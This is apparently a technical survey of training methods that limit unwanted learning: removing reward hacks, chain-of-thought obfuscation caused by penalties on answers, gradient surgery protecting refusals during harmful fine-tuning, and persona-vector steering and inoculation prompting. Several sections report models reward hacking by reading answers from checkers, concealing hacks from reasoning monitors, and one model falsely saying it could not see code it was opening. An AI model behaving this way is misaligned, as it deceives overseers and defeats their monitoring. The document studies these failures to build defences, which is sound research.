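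Surprisingly, GRAFT did better than perfect filtering. If it had only kept the hacks out of the retained parameters, the finished model should still have hacked about 30% of the time when told to. The retain adapter may instead have learned to counteract the forget adapter, since the two ran together on the honest transcripts, where training corrected any push towards hacking. Removing the forget adapter would then leave a model actively biased against hacking. Ward and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They do say that a model which ignores an instruction to look for exploits may not be desirable, since testers sometimes need a model to look for them.

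The result comes from one training run per method. The labels were a random sample of the hacks, so it doesn't test a monitor that consistently misses certain kinds of hack. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the monitors were simple rules and each attempt was a single reply. The researchers also chose tasks in which penalties were known to backfire. It is still unknown how often penalties backfire in ordinary training, or how GRAFT would work with a language model as the monitor.

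### When a penalty on answers changes the reasoning

Rewards can have side effects even when they measure the right thing. Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found this far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. A weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor the reasoning of a stronger one, o3-mini. Including the monitor in the reward helped when training was light, but it could also teach a model to keep misbehaving while its reasoning looked innocent. OpenAI advised penalising only what a monitor finds in the output, not what it finds in the reasoning.

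Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that this precaution isn't sufficient. A penalty computed only from the answer also changes the reasoning through the policy gradient, a problem they call feedback spillover.

Let z be the reasoning and y the answer. The reward is T + P, where T is the reward for completing the task and P is a penalty, zero or negative, that depends only on the answer. Leaving out the baseline, the update for one attempt is

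(T + P) · [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z)].

Multiplying this out gives four terms:

| Term | Effect | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T · ∇ log π(z given x) | Reinforces reasoning that leads to success | none needed |
| T · ∇ log π(y given x, z) | Reinforces successful answers | none needed |
| P · ∇ log π(z given x) | Discourages reasoning that precedes penalised answers | reward targeting |
| P · ∇ log π(y given x, z) | Discourages penalised answers, using parameters that also produce the reasoning | separate models |

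The third term causes conditional spillover. Suppose the model's answer mentions a shortcut 80% of the time when its reasoning does, and 20% of the time when its reasoning doesn't. If each answer that mentions the shortcut receives a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.8 when the reasoning mentions the shortcut and 0.2 when it doesn't. The update therefore makes reasoning that omits the shortcut more likely, even though the reasoning wasn't scored. This pressure disappears if the answers stop mentioning the shortcut regardless of the reasoning, so the amount of spillover can depend on whether the answers or the reasoning change first.

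Reward targeting deletes the third term:

T · ∇ log π(z | x) + (T + P) · ∇ log π(y | x, z).

The developer multiplies the reasoning tokens' gradients by the task reward alone and the answer tokens' gradients by the full reward. This intervention acts only on gradients, like the stop-gradient on a forecast's influence, and choosing between finished models by their total reward can undo either one.

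The fourth term causes parametric spillover. It is supposed to change only the answers, but the same parameters produce both parts. A model that learns to avoid a phrase in its answers may learn to avoid it everywhere. Reward targeting can't prevent this, because the developer needs the fourth term to train the answers.

The remedy for parametric spillover is "mind and face", proposed by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. One model, the mind, writes the reasoning, and a second model, the face, reads it and writes the answer. Gradients from the answer tokens update only the face. But if the mind is trained on the full reward, the third term still reaches it, so complete protection also requires reward targeting. With both fixes, the mind learns only from the task reward and the penalty affects only the face. Unlike reward targeting, mind and face requires deploying two models.

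### Spillover in three environments

In July 2025, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues published an early version of this work, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model that could finish its task only by reading the answer from the program that checked it, or by altering that program. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the model's output, the phrase almost vanished from its reasoning too, although the model still read the answer from a variable of that name. When a language model was the judge, the trained model sometimes wrote that it couldn't see the checking code in the same turn that it opened the file.

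Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the hack was easy and needed little reasoning, that the reward was designed to cause concealment, and that the model could earn nothing without cheating. He added that task completion was 11 percentage points lower in the runs with the judge, so concealment might make the model complete fewer tasks. One of the researchers answered that a run four times as long completed 87% of the tasks, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs, while the judge's score for the reasoning fell further. This weakens Shah's point about task completion, but it is a single run.

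The later paper covers three environments and reports averages over ten runs. In the table, the first number is the training reward, which combines the task reward and the penalty. The second is the share of reasoning texts that contain what the penalty targets. Most values are approximate.

| Environment | Penalty only | Penalty with both fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the answer from the checker, penalty on the word "verifier" | 1.0 and 0 | 1.0 and 0.85 |
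| The same task, penalty from a language-model judge | 0.45 and 0.06 | 0.53 and 0.21 |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | high and near 0 | 1.0 and 0.26 |
| Answering questions with a hint | high and low | near 0 and similar to training without a penalty |

The two fixes worked best in the first environment, which used an 8-billion-parameter model. With the judge, the reasoning mentioned the checker at least as often as in training without any penalty, where the share was 0.17. The model's behaviour did not improve, because it could succeed only by reading the answer. The fixes kept a record of the cheating in the reasoning, but the penalty still trained the model to leave it out of its answers, so someone who sees only the answers would be no better informed.

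In the polynomial task, the researchers penalised a 14-billion-parameter model for writing the fully expanded derivative in its answer. The expansion then disappeared from the reasoning as well. A reader objected that this isn't concealment, because if the unwanted behaviour is writing the expansion, a text without the expansion doesn't contain the behaviour. The researchers agreed, and now describe the task as a case where a penalty on answers greatly changed the reasoning, rather than one where the model hid something.

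In the third environment, a 4-billion-parameter model answered questions whose correct answers were random, so it could do well only by using a hint in the prompt. A judge penalised answers that mentioned the hint. Reward targeting and separate models each kept the hint visible in the reasoning but lowered the reward, and together they brought the reward close to zero. Because the reward includes the penalty, the low figure could reflect wrong answers, answers that still mentioned the hint, or both, any of which would mean that the combination failed to train what the developer had asked for.

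In all three environments, the model could complete the task without writing down the part that disappeared, so these results don't show that models can hide any reasoning they like. Drori and colleagues consider their findings compatible with earlier evidence that models don't conceal reasoning when they need to write it out to succeed. Reading an answer from a file takes very little reasoning. A penalty on answers might have less effect on a long plan for sabotage, which would take more.

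### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a more direct case, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model.

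During training, hack-related wording became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An observer who measured hacking by how often the model discussed it would have mistakenly thought that the penalty was working.

The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a much smaller drop than in the measure of wording. At the end of the run, someone reading the reasoning could still have found most of the hacks, though the share it didn't mention had more than tripled. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

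In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, hack-related wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct penalty was the cause. If that run still penalised shortcuts in the visible output, that penalty spilled over into the reasoning little or not at all, unlike the penalties in Drori and colleagues' experiments. Their penalties targeted mentions of a behaviour that the model needed in order to succeed, which may produce stronger spillover than penalising shortcuts that a model can simply stop taking.

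## Can editing conflicting gradients protect safety training during later fine-tuning?

Editing conflicting gradients can help a lot while the developer controls the fine-tuning. In one set of tests, a method that uses it kept unsafe answers to harmful prompts at about 4%, compared with 49% after ordinary fine-tuning, although gradient editing was only part of the method. The mathematical guarantee behind it covers only very small steps of plain gradient descent, and it doesn't apply once other people train the model with their own code.

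A few harmful examples in a customer's fine-tuning data can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Harmless data can also make a model less safe. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets, including harmless ones such as dialogue summaries and school maths problems. Every dataset made the models' answers to harmful requests more harmful.

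### Removing the part that conflicts

Let g_user be the gradient of the loss on the customer's data, and g_safe the gradient of a safety loss, which is high when the model answers harmful prompts that it should refuse. The gradients conflict if their dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) is negative. A small step that follows only the user gradient then raises the safety loss. When that happens, gradient surgery replaces the user gradient with

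g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe,

where ‖g_safe‖² is the sum of the squared entries of g_safe.

Take a model with two parameters, a user gradient of (3, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). Their product is −3 + 1 = −2, so they conflict. The squared length of the safety gradient is 2, so the formula gives (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2), whose product with the safety gradient is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted changes are:

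| Gradient used | User loss | Safety loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1), unedited | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| (2, 2), edited | −0.8 | 0 |

The customer gives up a fifth of the progress on this step.

The idea comes from continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, trace it to GEM, a 2017 method that projects each new task's gradient so that it doesn't work against earlier tasks. In 2020, Yu and colleagues applied projection to tasks learned at the same time, in a method called PCGrad. The safety version treats refusing as one of the tasks.

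The formula also shows that surgery is a form of reweighting, since it adds just enough of the safety gradient to the user gradient to cancel the conflict. Training on a weighted sum of the two losses also adds a multiple of the safety gradient, and in this example a fixed weight of 1 gives the same gradient, (2, 2). The advantage of surgery is that the weight rises automatically when the conflict gets worse.

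### Adaptive optimisers can restore the conflict

Adam and its variant AdamW rescale the update to each parameter, which can undo part of the edit. If the second parameter has recently had gradients four times as large as the first, the optimiser in effect turns (2, 2) into (2, 0.5). The product with the safety gradient is now −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the two conflict again and the predicted safety loss rises by 0.15. Without the edit, the same rescaling would have produced (3, 0.25) and a rise of 0.275, so the edit still prevents a little under half of the predicted rise.

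Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *UP-MOPD*, use a similar two-parameter example to prove that rescaling can make a step that would have helped two objectives harm one of them. Momentum and weight decay can have the same effect, and momentum can move a parameter whose current gradient is zero. They also measured how often this happens when merging the abilities of a medical model and a general one into a 4-billion-parameter model. In 1.65% of 1,391 steps, the combined gradient looked harmless to both sets of abilities but AdamW's update was predicted to damage one of them. In 8.34%, the gradient looked harmful but the update was fine.

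Those figures probably understate the problem for gradient surgery, because they describe unedited gradients. An edited gradient has a dot product of exactly zero with the safety gradient, so even slightly uneven rescaling can make it negative.

Zhu and colleagues solve this by projecting the update after the optimiser has computed it. In the example, this turns (2, 0.5) into (1.25, 1.25), which is orthogonal to the safety gradient again. Their merged model averaged 60.0 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.0 when they projected the gradient and 59.1 with no projection. The differences are small, and the benchmarks measured abilities rather than safety.

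A developer can also measure how much of the protection survives. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines leakage as the length of the rescaled update's component along the protected directions, divided by the update's total length. In the two-parameter example, leakage is 51% with surgery and 65% without it.

### Curvature and drift

Even with plain gradient descent, the edit doesn't fully protect safety training, because the formula uses only the slopes at the current parameters. If the safety loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, the edited step of (−0.2, −0.2) raises that loss by 0.04, although the change calculated from the slopes alone is zero. The unedited step raises it by 0.25.

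Springer and colleagues argue that curvature can do much more damage over many steps. Suppose a parameter x matters for the user's task and a parameter y matters for safety, with a user loss of −x − xy and a safety loss of y²/2. Training starts at x = y = 0, where the user loss slopes only along x, so the task seems unrelated to safety. As x grows, the user loss starts to slope along y too. After a short training time t, x is about t, y is about t²/2 and the safety loss is about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

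Springer and colleagues prove that safety damage grows at least this fast early in training under three conditions: safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the fine-tuning gradient at first has little or no component along them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path towards them. They found evidence for the first condition in real models, but consider the curvature needed to check the third too computationally demanding to calculate. They also tested whether the overlap between a model's weight changes and its safety-sensitive directions predicts harm. It mostly did when they trained all the weights, but not with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

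They conclude that defences based on gradients alone are insufficient. The argument is strongest against a projection that a developer computes once and never updates. If the developer recomputes the safety gradient at every step, the conflict in the toy example appears as soon as y moves. Gradient surgery then stops further drift, so only a small amount of damage occurs.

### Protecting refusals from a customer's data

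SafeGrad, which Yi and colleagues published in August 2025, recomputes the safety gradient at every step. It edits the customer's gradient if the two conflict, then adds the safety gradient. In the main tests, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 examples. Most were film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and between 5% and 25% were harmful. Another model then judged the fine-tuned model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers judged unsafe and the accuracy on the reviews.

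| Method | Unsafe, 5% harmful data | Unsafe, 25% harmful data | Unsafe, average of five levels | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 34.9 | 53.8 | 49.4 | 94.3 |
| SafeInstr, which mixes in safety examples | 3.1 | 37.5 | 22.8 | 94.2 |
| PTST, which adds a safety prompt after training | 3.7 | 19.7 | 11.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 93.7 |

Two other defences, Lisa and BESA, averaged 32.8% and 15.2%. SafeGrad averaged 2.9% on Llama 3 8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. SafeGrad also worked on news classification and school maths.

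It is harder to say how much of this comes from surgery. When 20% of the data was harmful, 32.7% of answers were unsafe with SafeInstr, 11.7% with surgery and an ordinary loss on refusals, and 4.4% with the full method. The full method replaces the ordinary loss with one that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's, and Yi and colleagues don't report results for that loss without surgery. The comparison with SafeInstr doesn't isolate the effect of surgery either, because SafeInstr mixes 100 safety examples into the customer's 1,000, while SafeGrad draws a separate batch of safety examples at every step and so trains on them far more often.

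The conflicts Yi and colleagues measured were also weak. The cosine between the two gradients, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for orthogonal ones, was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.05, surgery removes a component one-twentieth as long as the user gradient. Removing it could still matter if safety depends on a few sensitive directions, but the added safety loss may explain much of the result.

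Surgery acts only when the dot product of the safety and fine-tuning gradients is negative. The cosine for harmless data suggests that it will often do nothing during the kind of harmless fine-tuning that eroded safety in Springer and colleagues' experiments. It can't act at the first step, because the model is still identical to the original and the full method's safety gradient is zero.

Yi and colleagues write their algorithm as plain gradient descent but train with AdamW, so their plot of the cosine held at zero after surgery describes the gradients before AdamW rescales them. Adding the safety gradient gives some protection against this rescaling, but not always enough. In the two-parameter example, SafeGrad's full gradient is (2, 2) + (−1, 1) = (1, 3), which lowers the safety loss by 0.2. The earlier rescaling turns it into (1, 0.75), which raises the safety loss by 0.025.

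SafeGrad used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, almost four times the 7.3 used by ordinary fine-tuning. A version of SafeGrad with the ordinary refusal loss used 14.4. Zhang and colleagues consider such resource use prohibitive for very large models. They propose using a small model to find training examples whose gradients are nearly orthogonal to those of general-knowledge examples, then fine-tuning the large model on the selected examples in the usual way. This turns gradient surgery into data selection, and they designed it to preserve general knowledge rather than refusals.

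### Protecting general ability from safety training

Safety training can itself make a model worse at other tasks. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) presents OGPSA, which protects the model's other abilities during safety training rather than protecting safety during later fine-tuning. It computes gradients on about 200 examples for each ability to be kept, here helpfulness and truthfulness, and removes the component along those directions from every safety gradient.

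Unlike SafeGrad, OGPSA removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general-ability gradient even when the two don't conflict. For example, if the safety gradient is (−1, 1) and the general-ability gradient is (0, 1), their dot product is +1, so the safety step would also improve general ability. OGPSA still reduces the safety gradient to (−1, 0), which removes that improvement.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better in every row.

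| Test | Qwen: before, after, after with OGPSA | Llama: before, after, after with OGPSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3, 51.9, 64.0 | 67.3, 43.3, 57.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.9, 0.3, 3.3 |
| Safety (StrongReject) | 44.8, 95.5, 97.1 | 56.6, 99.9, 94.5 |
| Safety (WildChat) | 16.0, 65.8, 63.6 | 15.8, 59.4, 45.8 |

The instruction-following scores are good evidence that the projection preserves something useful. It barely reduces safety on Qwen, but it removes part of the safety gain on Llama.

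The headline figure is less reliable. Sun and colleagues average the percentage changes on ten tests and report that OGPSA raises the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. SimpleQA accounts for most of the improvement on Qwen and all of it on Llama. The models' original SimpleQA scores were so low that OGPSA's advantage of 2.5 points on Qwen counts as 75%, and 3 points on Llama as 158%. If SimpleQA is excluded, OGPSA raises the average gain on Qwen from 47.1% to 48.5% and lowers it on Llama from 31.4% to 28.6%.

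The protected directions go out of date quickly. In a version of the Qwen experiment that used only the answer pairs, the SimpleQA score was 1.57% without OGPSA and 3.35% when the researchers recomputed the directions every five steps. When they computed the directions only once, the score was 1.50%, so factual knowledge was no longer protected. This fits Springer and colleagues' warning about fixed projections.

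Ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, and OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes. Training with 10,000 general examples mixed in, the usual remedy, took 4 hours 5 minutes.

### Editing either gradient at random

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, August 2026) combines gradient surgery with a change to the forward pass. The method finds the neurons that best distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, switches them off for part of each training step, and trains the model to refuse without them. When the safety and user gradients conflict, it randomly chooses which one to edit, so that the edits don't always favor the same objective.

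The draw of which gradient to edit can determine whether a step lowers or raises the safety loss. In the two-parameter example, editing the user gradient and adding the safety gradient gives (1, 3), which lowers the safety loss by 0.2. Editing the safety gradient instead gives (−0.4, 1.2), and adding the user gradient gives (2.6, 2.2), which raises the safety loss by 0.04. NeuronGuard therefore lowers the safety loss on average in this example, but not at every step.

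The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B, each fine-tuned on 2,000 harmless examples of a task. When Llama was fine-tuned on film reviews, an attack that removes safety-related neurons succeeded 89% of the time without a defence, 22% with SafeNeuron (the best of six rival defences) and 4% with NeuronGuard. Five attacks that use specially written prompts succeeded 15–35% of the time without a defence and at most 1% with NeuronGuard. With NeuronGuard, Llama's accuracy on the reviews fell from 93% to 92%, but Qwen's accuracy on maths problems fell from 65% to 58%.

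Here the researchers did test the method without gradient surgery. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 59%, not far above guessing, and the neuron attack succeeded 80% of the time. Editing both gradients, as PCGrad does, gave 66% accuracy and a 22% attack success rate. Gao and colleagues edit only one gradient to avoid shrinking the update. But in the two-parameter example, editing both gives a longer update, so the poor result from editing both may have another cause. Their experiments also don't test the main problem SafeGrad addresses, because none of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

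| Method | Gradient it edits | Reference data | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGrad | The customer's, if there is a conflict | 100 safety examples, though 20 worked as well | 3.8 times the GPU memory-time |
| OGPSA | The safety gradient, always | About 200 examples per ability | 1.6 times the training time |
| NeuronGuard | Either one at random, if there is a conflict | 750 harmful and 750 harmless prompts | 829 seconds; 619 to 2,628 depending on how often it searches for neurons |

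### Models that resist further training

All three methods work only if the developer runs the training. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them without editing the gradients, so some researchers try to build models that later fine-tuning cannot easily change. TAR, a method from 2024, simulates harmful fine-tuning before release and adjusts the weights to make such fine-tuning less effective.

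*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) takes a more direct route by adding a layer that blocks the backward pass only for prohibited inputs, in effect a conditional stop-gradient. The developer first runs a set of harmful examples through the model and finds directions in which the resulting activations are almost zero. For each new input, the layer measures how much of the activation lies in those directions. If the share is small, the input resembles the harmful examples, and the layer sets the gradient to zero.

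The forward pass stays almost the same because the layer multiplies each activation vector by a number that depends on the vector, and a second layer undoes this. In a one-number version, the first layer turns an activation of 2 into 2³ = 8 and the second takes the cube root. The slopes of the two layers are then 12 and 1/12, which multiply to 1. By the chain rule, a layer followed by its exact inverse always passes the gradient on unchanged. Huang and colleagues originally meant the first layer's slope to vanish for harmful inputs, but since the second layer cancels any change in slope, the explicit rule that sets gradients to zero has to block them.

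The layer was tested on Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning the five layers immediately before it on harmful examples. In all six combinations of model and dataset, harmful requests succeeded exactly as often after fine-tuning as before. This is less impressive than it sounds because the developer's harmful reference examples covered the attacker's training data, and on two of the three datasets they were the same 100 examples. If the layer blocks every training example, the weights receive no gradient and the model has almost no way to change.

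The layer also blocks some harmless data. On the hardest dataset, it stopped 21% of harmless examples from training Qwen and 31% from training Llama. Huang and colleagues warn that the protection can weaken when harmful data differs from what the developer anticipated. They also assume users can't remove or replace the layer, which is a strong assumption for a model whose weights are public.

Huang and colleagues also retested three earlier safeguards. They have a competing method, so their evaluation is not neutral, but the results vary too much to support a general claim of durability. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after harmful fine-tuning.

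| Safeguard | Qwen, JailbreakBench | Llama, JailbreakBench | Qwen, BeaverTails | Llama, BeaverTails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55% | 74% | 21.5% | 78% |
| Booster | 16% | 62% | 30% | 43.5% |
| RepNoise | 53% | 8% | 38% | model no longer usable |
| Antibody | 4% | 0% | 13.5% | 7% |
| Gradient Immunity | 4% | 1% | 7% | 3.5% |

On the first dataset, RepNoise protected Llama but barely protected Qwen. On the second dataset, Qwen ended up more harmful with Booster or RepNoise than with no safeguard.

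Testers can't detect this kind of resistance from a model's outputs alone, because it lies in how the model responds to training. Huang and colleagues report that before the harmful fine-tuning, the success rate on JailbreakBench was 1% for Llama with each of the four safeguards and with none. Afterwards, the rates ranged from 0% to 74%. To see the difference, a tester has to fine-tune a copy of the model, and the result applies only to the kinds of data and training tested.

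## Can a model learn from data without picking up an unwanted trait in it?

A model can largely avoid picking up an unwanted trait from its training data, though it often learns less of something harmless in the same data too. The two main methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting, deliberately bring out the unwanted trait during training but not afterwards. In the most detailed comparison, each reduced an "evil" persona by about two thirds, and stronger settings removed almost all of it. Unlike gradient surgery, neither method needs a second objective to protect.

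### Traits as directions

A token's activations at a given layer form a vector, and some directions in the space of these vectors correspond to recognisable traits. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues published an automatic way to find such directions, called persona vectors. To find the vector for evil, they have the model answer the same questions twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once as a helpful assistant. They average the activations over each set of answers, then subtract the helpful average from the evil one. If the evil average were (3, 1) and the helpful average (1, 1), the persona vector would be (2, 0).

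Preventative steering adds a persona vector v to a layer's output during fine-tuning, so the layer passes on h + εv instead of h, where ε sets the strength. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model then no longer needs to shift in the direction of v to fit the data.

Inoculation prompting does something similar by changing the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. Without that instruction, the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on code that cheated its tests, using prompts that asked for cheating, and the models learned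 to cheat less. Prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually protected better. The exception was a base model that did not respond to any of the prompts, so their strengths could not be compared.

### Why adding a trait can reduce it

Making a model more evil during training can make it less evil in use, as a one-number example shows. Let h be the amount of the trait in the model's own activation, and s the amount that the vector or prompt supplies. Suppose the training text fits best when the total is 1, so the loss is (1 − h − s)². Gradient descent then changes h in proportion to 2(1 − h − s). The model starts at h = 0, and only h remains after training.

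| Supplied amount s | Loss at the start | Push on h at the start | h after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | +2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

If the supplied amount is slightly too small, the model has little left to learn. If it is too large, the model learns to counteract it and ends up with less of the trait than it started with. In the last row, this happens even though the starting loss is no lower than without any defence.

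### What happens to the gradient

Grant and colleagues looked for this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their "heavy" dataset contains 4,681 evil answers to ordinary questions. When a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, for example, the answer recommends gaslighting and isolating the person. For each token they calculated

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v),

where L is the loss, h the activation and v the persona vector. A positive cosine means that changing the activation so as to lower the loss would also strengthen the trait. A negative cosine means that it would weaken the trait. In the table, the cosines and losses come from the model before training, and a language model scored the trait from 0 to 100 afterwards, with the vector or prompts removed.

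| | No defence | Steering | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | +0.0122 | −0.0214 | +0.0023 |
| Loss per token | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| Trait after moderately evil data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Trait after heavy data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Effect on a trait the model already had | – | −61.0 | −0.7 |

Steering reversed the sign of the cosine, and prompting brought it close to zero. Training changes activations only by changing the weights, so its effect on them may not match this push. To measure that effect, Grant and colleagues took a single training step on each of 100 examples, then measured the activations without the vector. In every example, the step moved the activations at the steered layer away from the trait, compared with an undefended step.

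The losses don't fully fit a common explanation of both methods, which *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes as "explaining away" the trait. On this account, the vector or prompt accounts for the trait, so the weights don't have to. If this were the full explanation, both methods should make the evil text easier to predict. The prompts did, but steering at the main strength of 2 made it harder. Steering lowered the loss only up to a strength of about 1, yet the trait score kept falling, from 63.3 at strength 1 to 2.8 at strength 9. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, close to where the cosine changed sign, as in the one-number example. The loss and the cosine may therefore be two measures of the same process.

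The last row of the table shows how each defense changed the result of training an already evil model on more evil data, compared with continuing that training undefended. Steering removed most of the existing trait, and the final score depended on the strength of the vector, not the model's starting score. The one-number example predicts this for steering, but it wrongly predicts that a prompt would also remove an existing trait. Grant and colleagues suggest that a model that already writes evil text has low loss on it, which leaves little for a prompt to reduce.

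Their choice of prompts made inoculation look somewhat weaker than in earlier work. They drew one of three prompts at random for each example, while other teams used a single fixed prompt. A single prompt almost completely prevented the trait in a fresh model. In a moderately evil model, single prompts lowered the score by an average of 4.8 points relative to undefended training, while steering lowered it by 28.2.

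The cosine also doesn't reliably rank the methods. Steering shifted it further than prompting in nine combinations of trait and model, yet on Llama 3.1 8B the evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with prompting. For hallucination, steering shifted the gradient strongly but lowered the trait score only from 99.3 to 86.0. The cosine is still a useful check before training, and measuring it takes little compute. It correctly predicted that the "evil" vector would also protect against sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and that the sycophancy vector would do little against evil.

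### Editing the gradient directly

A change in the cosine could accompany the protection without causing it. To test whether it was the cause, Grant and colleagues left the forward pass alone and edited the backward pass at every layer, so this is a gradient-only intervention in the strict sense. For each token, they forced the part of the push along the persona vector to point away from the trait, forced it to point towards the trait, or removed it. The table shows trait scores after one pass through the evil data instead of the usual three.

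| Defence | Unedited | Forced away | Forced towards | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Prompting | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing this component away from the trait prevented the trait without any other defence, while forcing it towards the trait overrode both defences. Forcing it towards the trait also produced a score of 97.7 when the model trained only on harmless answers, so inspecting the training data would have revealed nothing wrong. The same edits along a random direction had almost no effect on the undefended model.

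But the component doesn't fully explain either defence. Removing it weakened the protection steering gave but didn't eliminate it, and made no difference to prompting. Measured by squared size, less than 8% of steering's change to the gradient lay along the persona vector.

Forcing the gradient is also not a practical defence. When Grant and colleagues kept forcing it away from the trait for three passes, the training loss fell to 2.03 and then rose to 7.61. The model produced only strings of disconnected words, so its evil score was zero. Forcing applies the same push at every step, so the activations keep moving, whereas the push from ordinary steering fades once the model has compensated for the vector. Steering at strengths of 100 or more ruined the model in the same way.

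### Why removing a concept from the gradient may fail

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn maths from text written in pirate speak without learning to talk like a pirate. The developer could identify the directions that represent pirate speak and remove them from every gradient. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in February 2026, argues that this fails because the model learns another way to express the concept. The "removed" column is relevant to this argument, which is about removing a fixed concept direction, not about the projection between two objectives that SafeGrad uses.

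Goodfire develops methods for controlling what models learn, so it has an interest in the answer. Its essay includes no experiment in which projection fails. The essay shows one gradient broken down into labelled features. Goodfire also says that training has not so far bypassed some other edits to the gradient, but it does not give the results.

The experiment by Grant and colleagues, two of whom work at Goodfire, is better evidence. Removing the "evil" component at all 28 layers left the trait score at 89.6, compared with 90.0 without the edit. This supports Goodfire's conclusion for one trait in one model, but not necessarily its explanation. The trait may have shifted to other directions during training, or it may have depended mainly on them from the start. Measuring which directions carried the trait at several points in training could distinguish these possibilities.

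Bhalla and colleagues describe a related failure. They trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, some of which taught compliance with harmful requests. To strengthen refusals, they steered the model with a refusal vector while it processed the preferred answers. This worked poorly, and the vector had less effect on the model after training. Steering on the rejected answers instead, so that the vector accounted for the unwanted lesson, worked better. They consider it plausible that the model had learned to bypass the first intervention, but they didn't observe this directly.

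Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes a concept from the activations during training. If v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the layer passes on h − (h · v)v instead of the activation h. By the chain rule, the gradient passed back through this step also has no component along v. The method therefore includes the projection that Goodfire criticises, but it also changes the forward pass. Later layers can't use that direction during training, which may make them less likely to rely on the concept, though they could still get it from other directions that carry the same information. Goodfire lists this method and preventative steering among its inspirations.

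### What else the model fails to learn

Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters to measure how much each defence also stops the model from learning other traits. A perfectly selective defence would stop the model from learning to be evil but still let it learn to write in capitals.

| Defence | Evil score | Capital letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
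| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| One prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Neither defence was very selective. The settings that nearly eliminated the evil trait also blocked most of the capitals. Conversely, a single prompt that asked only for capitals reduced the evil score to 18% of the undefended model's. With the training recipe of Tan and colleagues, the same prompt reduced it only to 79%, so selectivity depends heavily on the details of training.

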